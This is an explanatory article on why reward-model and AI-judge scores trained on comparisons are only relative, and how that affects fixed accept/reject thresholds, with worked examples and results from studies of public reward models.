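# Setting accept and reject thresholds on verifier scores that are only relative

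## Ranking outputs and accepting outputs are different tasks

A verifier is a model or procedure that scores an AI system's output for quality or correctness. The output is usually a language model's response to a prompt, but it can also be a patch to a program or the record of everything an AI agent did on a task. Developers use the scores to train models, filter training data, choose among drafts, and decide whether to show an answer to anyone. The last use requires a threshold. The system accepts outputs that score at or above it, and rejects the rest or sends them to a slower, more reliable check, such as human review.

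It is hard to set an accept threshold for many verifiers because they learned from comparisons. Their scores show which of two responses to a prompt is better, but not whether either is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot that writes several drafts and sends the best. When no draft would satisfy the customer, it sends the least bad one instead of handing the conversation to a human agent, as it should. Writing more drafts doesn't solve this, because a larger batch also gives a flawed verifier more chances to overrate a bad draft. In their experiments, the number of such failures more than doubled as the batch grew from 1 draft to 32.

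### Where the scores come from

A reward model is a network that maps a prompt and a response to one number. Its usual training data are pairwise preferences, in which a person or another AI sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to the scores. If response y scores d points more than response z, the formula puts the probability that y wins at 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the recorded choices. Only the gap enters the formula, so this training does not determine the overall level of the scores.

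Other reward models learn to predict the grade an annotator gave each response by itself, say for helpfulness from 0 to 4. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took their grades from real conversations. They had a language model read what users wrote after each response and sort it by level of satisfaction, which left 186,000 examples on four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their reward model estimates the probabilities that satisfaction lies above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The expected grade, between 1 and 4, is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities.

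When a program can check the answer, the label can be "correct" or "incorrect". Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a test set this way from existing benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other fields. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model and used each benchmark's checker, such as a set of unit tests, to mark every response correct or incorrect. The same kind of label can train a verifier to predict correctness directly.

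An AI judge is a general language model, with no special training, that a developer prompts to rate or compare outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the judge for a rating from 1 to 20 and explain that 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. When the judge wrote only its most probable number, 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of command-line tasks ended in a tie. Kwok and colleagues therefore average over all the ratings the model might have written, weighting each by its probability. The judge sees two attempts at the task side by side when it rates them, and the method uses the gap between the two ratings to pick a winner. This doesn't test whether 10 really is the borderline, so an output rated above 10 may not be acceptable, although the scale's wording suggests that it is.

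The question a developer asks a judge matters as much as which model answers it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge receives a website's code and a log of an interaction with it. In one task, the judge decides which of two websites is better. In another, it marks each requirement on a list as working, broken or unverifiable, which is already a verdict on a single website. Developers often prefer to ask for a comparison when there is no checkable answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used pairwise judging for such tasks on the grounds that they benefit from relative judgements.

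All these verifiers can score a complete output. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that finding a faulty step and telling right final answers from wrong ones are different abilities. A threshold that works for steps may therefore not work for final answers.

### Picking, filtering and accepting

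Suppose a reward model has scored two answers to each of two prompts. Prompt A is easy, and it has a correct answer that scores 1.2 and a wrong one that scores −0.8. Prompt B is hard, and both its answers are wrong, with scores of 4.0 and 3.1. Both scores for B are a few points too high, perhaps because the answers are long and technical and the reward model gives such answers higher scores.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, does as well as possible here. It keeps the correct answer for A and a wrong one for B, because B has no correct response. It only needs the scores to be in the right order within each prompt, so a prompt offset, an amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, doesn't change which response it keeps.

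Developers filter a pool when they want, say, the best 30% of a large set of responses to many prompts as training data. The order then has to hold across prompts. Keeping the higher-scoring half of the four answers means keeping the 4.0 and the 3.1, both wrong, and discarding the only correct answer. If the reward model had scored both answers to B five points lower, the ranking within each prompt would have been the same, but the filter would have kept the two answers to A. This kind of filter also keeps the same share of responses however bad the pool is, so even a perfect order across prompts does not make the kept responses good.

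Accepting or rejecting a single response requires a score whose absolute value is meaningful. A threshold of 1 accepts the correct answer to A and rejects the wrong one, but it also accepts both wrong answers to B. Changing the threshold does not help, because any threshold that accepts the correct answer to A, at 1.2, also accepts the wrong answers to B, at 3.1 and 4.0. A threshold could work only if a given score indicated the same adequacy under both prompts.

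Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make the same distinction in *Poolwise*. Adding the same offset to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not affect pairwise comparison or best-of-N, but it changes which responses a filter keeps and which a global threshold accepts. Filtering and accepting also differ from each other. If all scores are passed through one increasing function, such as doubling them and adding 7, the filter keeps the same responses, but an unchanged threshold accepts different ones. The share of responses a threshold keeps also varies with the data. For five of the six reward models they tested, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on part of one data set kept 46 to 60% on another.

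Skill at ranking outputs is weak evidence of skill at accepting them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two otherwise matched versions of a small reward model on human ratings. One learned each prompt's average rating as well as the differences between responses, and the other learned only the differences. The second version was slightly better at ordering pairs within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%) but worse at selecting the top 30% of a pool. The responses it selected had human ratings averaging 0.118 points lower on the 0 to 4 scale, which is about a quarter of the first version's gain over random selection.

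A judge's scores can also look good overall but be poor for choosing among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across the whole set, its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would consider decent. Within prompts the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the best of four responses by these ratings captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choice offers over random choice. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Ties caused much of the remaining loss, since the judge used only about 20 distinct numbers and gave equal ratings to two thirds of the pairs. On a separate set of pairs, asking the judge which response was better raised the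 captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates both figures, but both come from the same pairs. Asking for a comparison therefore produced the better ranking, but the answer doesn't indicate how good either response is.

### Ordinal, interval and absolute scales

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) classifies scales by how their numbers can all be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which, and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, the sizes of gaps can also be compared, but the unit and the zero are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit use different units and zeros, but either can be used to tell whether today's temperature rise was bigger than yesterday's. On an absolute scale,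 such as a count of the people in a room, the numbers can't be changed at all.

Suppes and Zinnes also describe a difference scale, on which the unit is fixed and only an added constant is free. Pairwise training gives roughly this within one prompt, where a gap of 2 always means an 88% chance that the higher-scored output wins the comparison. Scores from different prompts can't be compared this way, because each prompt can have its own constant. The scores are like readings from thermometers in different rooms, each with its zero at a different, unknown temperature. The readings can show that the kitchen has warmed by two degrees since the morning, but not whether it is warmer than the bedroom or whether either room is warm enough.

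One cannot tell from the numbers alone which kind of scale they are on. As Suppes and Zinnes point out, one has to know what the numbers represent. A judge's 14 out of 20 looks more absolute than a reward model's 1.2, but it may be just as relative.

Accepting outputs, though, requires only one point on the scale with a known meaning, not an absolute scale. This is the zero point, where a response is just good enough or equal to some stated reference. For example, a workshop that needs material harder than steel can use the Mohs scale if it knows where steel falls on it.

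### Error rates and probabilities

A threshold's false accept rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. Raising the threshold never increases the false accept rate and never decreases the false reject rate. The rates for the four answers above, three bad and one good, are as follows.

| Threshold | Accepted scores | False accept rate | False reject rate |
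|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | all four | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 1 | 1.2, 3.1, 4.0 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | 3.1, 4.0 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 5 | none | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

The share of accepted outputs that are bad, which is what a user experiences, depends on how common bad outputs are as well as on the false accept and false reject rates. Suppose a threshold accepts every good output and 10% of bad ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad, it accepts 910, of which 10 (about 1%) are bad. If 900 are bad, it accepts 190, of which 90 (nearly half) are bad. Rho and Lee therefore report precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good, alongside the false accept rate.

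The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good outputs accepted against the share of bad outputs accepted at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5. In the example, the correct answer outscores only one of the three wrong ones, so the AUC is 1/3, which is worse than chance, even though the reward model made no ranking mistakes within either prompt.

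A published AUC may measure something narrower. Before computing theirs, Frick and colleagues dropped prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, since a reward model has nothing to choose between there, and then rescaled the scores for each remaining prompt to run from 0 to 1. The same steps would remove prompt B from the example and raise its AUC to 1. They suit the paper's purpose, which was to predict how useful a reward model is for training, but they remove the cases in which a threshold would fail.

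Even an AUC computed across prompts measures only order. Calibration is a stronger condition, which requires a fraction p of the outputs that score p to be correct or acceptable. Out of 1,000 outputs that score 0.8, for example, about 800 should be correct. Halving every score wouldn't change the AUC but would ruin the calibration, so calibrated probabilities are on an absolute scale.

Peng and colleagues call their reward model well calibrated because its choice between two responses is right more often when the gap between the scores is wide. This calibration applies to comparisons between responses. Under prompt B the gap is 0.9, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 71% chance that a human judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer. That probability may be accurate even if both answers are wrong.

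## Why training on comparisons leaves the zero point open

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scoring answer to prompt B a 71% chance of winning, and it would give the same 71% if both scores were 5 or 500 points lower. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is calculated from these probabilities, so it would stay the same too.

### The loss does not depend on the offset

Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ the response that an annotator preferred, y⁻ the other one, and σ(d) the Bradley–Terry formula 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice:

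loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Now add a prompt offset c(x) to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The function c can be anything, say 5 for one prompt and −300 for the next. For any two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it is the same for r and r′. Pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher) and the best-of-N choice also depend only on such differences, so they are the same too. More data of the same kind can't distinguish r from r′, because both give the same difference for every same-prompt pair.

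The table applies four sets of offsets to the example, assuming annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer under each prompt. The score gaps stay at 2.0 and 0.9 and the preference probabilities at 0.88 and 0.71, so the average loss is 0.234 in every row.

| Offset for A | Offset for B | Scores for A (correct, wrong) | Scores for B (both wrong) | Accepted at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
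| 0 | 0 | 1.2, −0.8 | 4.0, 3.1 | A's correct answer, both of B's |
| 0 | −5 | 1.2, −0.8 | −1.0, −1.9 | A's correct answer |
| −2 | 0 | −0.8, −2.8 | 4.0, 3.1 | both of B's |
| +3 | −5 | 4.2, 2.2 | −1.0, −1.9 | both of A's |

The second row makes no errors, while the third accepts two wrong answers and rejects the only correct one. Training on comparisons does not favor either row.

This does no harm when developers use a reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which is mostly what they build reward models for. The training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model. Training only shifts probability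 among responses to the same prompt, so an offset they all share has no effect.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The trained model then implies a score for each response, which is a positive constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before. This score has a definite zero, where training left the probability unchanged, but that zero is no use as an accept threshold. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1 both before and after training, so they can't all fall. At least one possible response to every prompt therefore scores zero or higher, even if every response is wrong.

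### One free constant per prompt

In its classical use, the Bradley–Terry model has only one free constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) describes the standard case, a finite set of items with one score each, and fixes the constant by requiring the scores to sum to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave those differences, and therefore the predictions, unchanged.

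However, if two chess leagues never play each other, each can have its own zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, in general, scores that fit the choice probabilities exactly are unique up to one constant when chains of comparisons connect all the items. Reward-model data usually contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts, so each prompt is like a separate league. Such a data set with 100,000 prompts leaves at least 100,000 constants undetermined.

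Annotators could link the separate score scales of different prompts by comparing responses across prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt, and argue that cross-prompt pairs tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly. Enough of these comparisons would reduce the free constants from one per prompt to one overall. Scores would then be comparable across prompts, but the zero point, which a threshold needs, would still depend on the remaining constant.

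Comparisons can fix even that constant if one of the options has a known value. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied rewards that add up over the steps of an agent's behaviour. If people can compare clips of any length, including an empty clip with a total reward of 0, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every step, including its level. The zero point is therefore open because annotators don't make the comparisons that would reveal it. A text response has no natural equivalent of the empty clip, although some training losses add an artificial one.

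Developers often set a zero by convention, using one number for all prompts. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to a mean of zero because the training problem left their position undetermined. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, added a constant that gave responses written by its labelers an average score of 0. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) did the same for a summarisation model, using reference summaries instead of labelers' responses. In both papers, zero marks the average score of the reference responses over a whole data set. Adding the same constant to every score can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. Subtracting the mean of the four scores in the example, 1.875, leaves A's answers at −0.675 and −2.675 and B's at 2.125 and 1.225, so a threshold at zero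 accepts only the two wrong answers to B.

### The unit depends on how noisy the comparisons are

If two responses to the same prompt have rewards 2 apart, the higher-scoring one has an 88% chance of being preferred. Converting that gap into a difference in true value requires an assumption about annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that each annotator sees each response's true value plus a personal bias, and picks the response that looks better. They also assume that, across annotators, the difference between the biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, whose fixed spread sets the unit of the reward scale. If the biases varied twice as much, the same true difference would produce a gap half as large.

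The size of a score gap also depends on the noise assumed in annotators' choices. If annotators choose one response over another 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 2.0. If the biases instead follow a normal distribution, an alternative that Sun and colleagues also discuss, the gap is about 1.2 standard deviations. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, and adding that assumption to the Bradley–Terry model raises the gap to about 2.5. A threshold three points above some reference would therefore require a different win rate against that reference under each assumption, although all three fit the 88% equally well.

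Xing makes the same point with a multiplier for the annotator's attention. The choices determine only the product of attention and the true gap, so a small learned gap can mean that two responses are about equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. To show how much people vary, he uses an existing data set in which 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, with true differences set by the experimenters. One step of difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant (right about 61% of the time) and by 2.70 for the most sensitive (about 94%). Reward models trained on these two people's choices would learn gaps that differ by a factor of six for the same bars. The task was perceptual, so the factor may be different for judgements of text.

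If all comparisons are equally noisy, the noise only stretches or shrinks the scale, but if some pairs are harder to judge than others, there may be no consistent scale. Xing constructs a case with three responses, A, B and C, from best to worst. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

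The gaps between scores are meaningful only if the comparisons contain some noise. As Skalse and colleagues point out, if annotators never made mistakes, they would always choose the better response, whether it was slightly or far better, and the comparisons would reveal only the order. Noisy comparisons also reveal the sizes of the gaps, but only if the noise has the assumed form and there is enough data to estimate the probability that one response is preferred to another.

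### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly to improve a language model's outputs. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two prompt–response pairs as the true reward does. Its scores can then be any strictly increasing function of the true reward. Replacing each score s in the example with e^s gives 3.3 and 0.4 for A and 54.6 and 22.2 for B. Best-of-N still picks the same answers, but the Bradley–Terry probabilities rise from 0.88 to 0.95 for A and from 0.71 to almost 1 for B. A threshold of 1 on the new scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0 on the old ones.

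Their definition also covers pairs from different prompts, whose order same-prompt comparisons cannot establish. When only the order within each prompt matters, a different increasing function can transform each prompt's scores without changing that order. Two prompts' scores can then differ in scale and shape as well as in offset.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with ordinary classification. They label each response "won" or "lost", separate the pairs, and train a classifier to predict the label of a single response. The reward is the predicted log-odds of winning. This loss fixes the level, since a score of 0 means an even chance of winning. But every comparison produces one winner and one loser, so the labels for each prompt average one half, however good or bad its responses are. If annotators chose with the probabilities in the example, the ideal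 classifier would give A's answers 2.0 and −2.0 and B's answers 0.9 and −0.9. A threshold at zero would accept one answer to each prompt, and one of the accepted answers would be wrong. Sun and colleagues judged their reward models by best-of-N, which suits their purpose but can't reveal this problem.

### The same problem in search ranking

The same problem arose earlier in search engines. A ranking network scores each document for a given query, and its training often uses only the order of the documents. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation*, define a loss as translation-invariant if adding a constant to all the scores in a list leaves it unchanged. Two standard ranking losses, the pairwise logistic loss and the softmax loss, have this property. The pairwise logistic loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. The softmax loss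 turns a list of scores into shares, e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j), and compares them with the relevance labels. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_i) gives 1 / Σ_j e^(s_j − s_i), which also contains only differences between scores. Because each query has its own list, the constant can differ from query to query.

Qin and colleagues ran into this problem when they used one network's scores as training targets for another. Scores of 10000.001 and 10000.0 rank two documents correctly, but a second network can hardly learn such a small difference. They therefore shifted and rescaled the scores before training the second network, choosing the shift and scale by trial on held-out data.

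Online advertising needs absolute scores more directly. The predicted probability that a user will click on an ad is used in the auction and in setting the price, so a correct ranking isn't enough. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) measured how wrong the probabilities can be when the ranking is good. They trained the same type of network on a public search data set with two losses, the softmax loss and a pointwise logistic loss, which compares σ(s) for each document with that document's label, relevant or not. The two networks ranked almost equally well, scoring 0.458 for softmax and 0.463 for pointwise on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Bai and colleagues then read σ(s) as the probability that a document is relevant and computed the log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors. The pointwise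 network had a log loss of 0.60 and the softmax network 23.8, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%.

The pointwise loss fixes the level because it is smallest when σ(s) equals the true probability of relevance. Adding a constant to the scores moves σ(s) away from that probability and raises the loss.

A regression loss on ratings works in the same way. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show this by splitting the average squared error over a prompt's responses into the error in the differences between responses and the squared error in their mean. Suppose annotators rate B's two answers 1.0 and 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the reward model predicts 4.0 and 3.1. The first part is zero because the predicted gap is right. The second is 9 because the predicted mean is 3 points too high, so training pushes both predictions down. The Bradley–Terry loss would leave the mean where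 it is. Because the reward model learns the level from the ratings, it also learns any leniency in them. A prediction of 3 means that annotators would give about a 3, and someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

### An undetermined level can still be informative

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision-making models, concludes that a single Bradley–Terry score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning and that uses such as safety checks require a further calibration step. This is right about what the training guarantees, but it doesn't follow that the level of a score is meaningless. The proof shows that r and r + c fit the comparisons equally well for every c, but not which of these functions a training run will produce, and the c that results from training isn't random.

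If a reward model were a table with a separate entry for each prompt and response, the offsets would stay where they started. A neural network instead uses the same parameters for all prompts. In a simple version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response, and a training step changes a weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, is the same for both responses, so it cancels out and the comparisons never train its weight. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds a related effect in real reward models, where the size of an update depends both on how wrong the prediction was and on how far apart the network's internal representations of the two responses are.

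The weights of response features apply to every prompt, though. Suppose refusals usually lose to real answers, and the network learns to subtract 3 points for a refusal. If all the responses to a new prompt are refusals, all their scores drop by 3. No annotator compared these responses with responses to other prompts, but their low scores correctly indicate that none of them is helpful.

The same mechanism can make the level misleading. If a network has learned to add points for length and jargon, it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt that calls for long, technical answers. This may have happened with prompt B.

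Theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's score gaps approach the true ones under smoothness assumptions and with enough comparisons. Their bound applies to pairs drawn like the training pairs, so if the two responses in each training pair always share a prompt, it doesn't cover gaps between prompts. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's average reward on a prompt includes the arbitrary constant and so "need not be learnable even in principle". But a simple linear model in that paper predicted a good part of this average from the prompt alone.

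They offer two explanations as speculation. Preference data sets typically contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalise more easily if it uses one scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt. Either would make the level of the scores informative to some degree, but being predictable from the prompt doesn't prove that the level tracks quality, because a bias towards long answers would be predictable too. Finding out what the level means for a particular reward model requires comparing its scores with quality labels from many different prompts.

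## How much released verifiers say across prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made this comparison in late 2026. Their main results cover six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses. In all six, the level of the scores contained information about quality, even where training had not determined that level, but the scores also contained offsets unrelated to quality.

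### Selecting from a pool

The test puts responses to many prompts into one pool, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and measures the quality of the kept responses with outside labels. The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a data set in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, so 30% is 454 of the 1,512 responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The six reward models reached 3.20 to 3.33, which is 41 to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

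Most of the gap between these models and perfect selection came from how many responses they kept from each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept each model's ranking within prompts and used the ratings to calculate the best number to keep from each prompt. This closed 0.36 to 0.48 points of the gap, while errors in the rankings within prompts accounted for only 0.04 to 0.06 points. The calculation overstates what a real verifier could gain, because HelpSteer has one annotator per response and the optimal numbers also fit that annotator's mistakes.

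### Removing the level

Keeping the better responses to each prompt raises the average by itself, so a good selection doesn't prove that the level of the scores is informative. To test the level separately, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve other responses to each prompt, scored these, and subtracted their mean score from the score of every candidate. The subtraction is a prompt offset, so it doesn't change the ranking within a prompt. If the original levels had been arbitrary, removing them should have improved the selection. Instead, the selected responses became less helpful for all six models.

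| Reward model | Learned from | Average rating of selected responses | Change after subtraction | Share of gain over random selection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 74% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 39% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 33% |
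| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 25% |
| Mistral-7B model for DPA | ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 14% |

The models trained on comparisons lost the largest share of their gain, although their training never rewarded them for getting the level right. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and the last two in the table were trained partly on HelpSteer data, which may have helped them. But the result shows that the level of a comparison-trained score is not always meaningless.

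For the first model in the table, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The responses removed had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the average across all selected responses fell by half of that difference, or 0.33. Across the six models, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, and the third with the worst-rated responses gained a similar number. When a reward model gives every response to a hard prompt a low score, the least bad of them score high after the subtraction.

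Subtracting only part of the mean didn't help either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the best fraction on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero for every model except one, where it was a tenth on one of the two halves. The size of the loss depended on which language models wrote the references.

They repeated the test on two other pools. One consisted of 4,000 summaries of news articles, labelled by how much of the important content each covered. The subtraction lowered coverage for five of the six models, though one of the five drops was within the margin of error. The other came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Here the share of selected responses that followed their instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.

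Of the three pools, IFEval best matches an accept-or-reject decision, because each response either passes or fails. All six responses passed on 218 of its 541 prompts, and all six failed on 54. On these prompts, about half of the total, how a verifier ranks the responses does not matter, and only the level of the scores can indicate whether to accept any of them.

### Training with and without the level

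In the matched training experiment, a reward model that learned each prompt's average rating selected better responses than one that learned only the differences. A third version learned averages assigned at random from other prompts, to test whether the benefit came from the averages themselves or merely from having an extra term in the loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained all three versions on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, at two model sizes with five training runs each, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts.

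| Size (parameters) | Averages learned | Average rating of selected responses | Pairs ordered correctly within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | none | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | none | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The version with correct averages selected better responses than the other two in every run at both sizes. But a developer who chose by accuracy within prompts would have picked the version with no averages each time.

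A second experiment used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a successor data set, and included a version trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. At the larger size, this version was 0.02 rating points worse than the one with correct averages at picking the best of four responses, a difference that could be chance. When both selected from the whole pool, the Bradley–Terry version was 0.18 points worse.

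The second experiment also measured how much information about the level a network's scores contain when nothing in its training fixes the level. The version that learned only differences selected responses with an average rating of 3.18. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the reference means, the average fell to 3.02, and the version lost almost half of its advantage over random selection. The information about the level must have come from how the network generalises. The version with shuffled averages lost less than half as much from the subtraction (0.07 points), as one would expect if its training had pushed the level towards wrong values.

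### Offsets that don't track quality

In the HelpSteer2 validation data, the share of the variance in annotators' ratings that lay between prompts was about zero, so knowing the prompt is almost no help in predicting a response's rating. But 34 to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores lay between prompts, and most of that variation can't reflect helpfulness as these annotators saw it. On HelpSteer, the share was 26% for the ratings and 45 to 65% for the eighteen public verifiers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested there. That comparison is less clear, because random errors by single annotators lower the share for ratings, and correcting for them raises it to somewhere between 32 and 55%.

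Some of the excess varies with prompt length. On HelpSteer2 prompts with a single user message, every public verifier gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves hardly differed. A single threshold for all prompts would therefore reject more good answers to long prompts than to short ones.

To measure how much of the level is informative, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the four HelpSteer responses to each prompt into two pairs. The pairs' average human ratings correlated at 0.38, which indicates how much quality differs between prompts. The reward models' average scores for one pair correlated with the human ratings of the other at 0.22 to 0.31, so the scores reflected a good part of this difference. On answers to Reddit posts, with votes in place of ratings, the votes for the two sets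 of answers correlated at 0.54, but the reward models' scores for one set correlated with the votes for the other at only 0.00 to 0.09. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because votes also depend on how many people saw a post.

All of these offsets can affect a fixed threshold. For example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds on one half of HelpSteer to keep 30% of responses. For five of the six models, these thresholds kept 26 to 35% on the other half of HelpSteer but 46 to 60% on HelpSteer2. Only the sixth model, Skywork-Reward-Llama, stayed close to 30% on HelpSteer2, at 32 to 33%.

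Accepting more responses isn't necessarily a mistake, because the new ones might be better. The accepted responses from HelpSteer2 had average ratings of 3.2 to 3.4, about the same as on HelpSteer, but the share rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3% to 3–9%. For the DPA model, it rose from 0.4% to 8% in one of the two tests. A developer who monitored only the average rating of accepted responses would have missed this increase. The two data sets had different annotators and rating procedures, so differences in labeling may explain part of it.

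### Agreement between prompts and within them

In March 2026, Landesberg examined the opposite use of scores, choosing among responses to one prompt. Choosing by GPT-5's ratings achieved only 21% of the possible gain, although the ratings had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. The four responses to each prompt came from Llama models of similar quality, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-5 picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

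Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's ratings and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation r then has two parts:

r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

Here r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, and r_within, which was 0.27, is the correlation between the deviations. The second part is therefore 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06, and only this part helps in choosing the best of four. The remaining 0.41 comes from the prompt averages, which implies that r_between was about 0.53.

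Two imaginary judges show how much the two abilities can differ. The first gives every response to a prompt that prompt's average reference score. Its overall correlation with the reference scores is √0.81, or 0.90, but it can't choose among responses to the same prompt, so it captures none of the gain. The second rates each response by exactly how far its reference score is above or below the prompt's average. It always picks the best response and captures the whole gain, but its overall correlation is √0.19, or 0.44, which is lower than GPT-5's. The first judge would be much better for accepting and rejecting responses in this data set, because most of the variation in quality is between prompts.

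The two studies therefore agree. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the part of the score that contributes nothing to best-of-4, and removing it made selection across prompts worse. The same judge can be useful for deciding which prompts have an acceptable answer but poor at finding the best answer to any one of them. How useful the first ability is depends on how much actual quality differs between prompts. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variance in Landesberg's reference scores, 26% in HelpSteer's ratings, and almost none in HelpSteer2's. Even a high correlation between prompts doesn't show where to set the threshold, because adding 10 points to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged.

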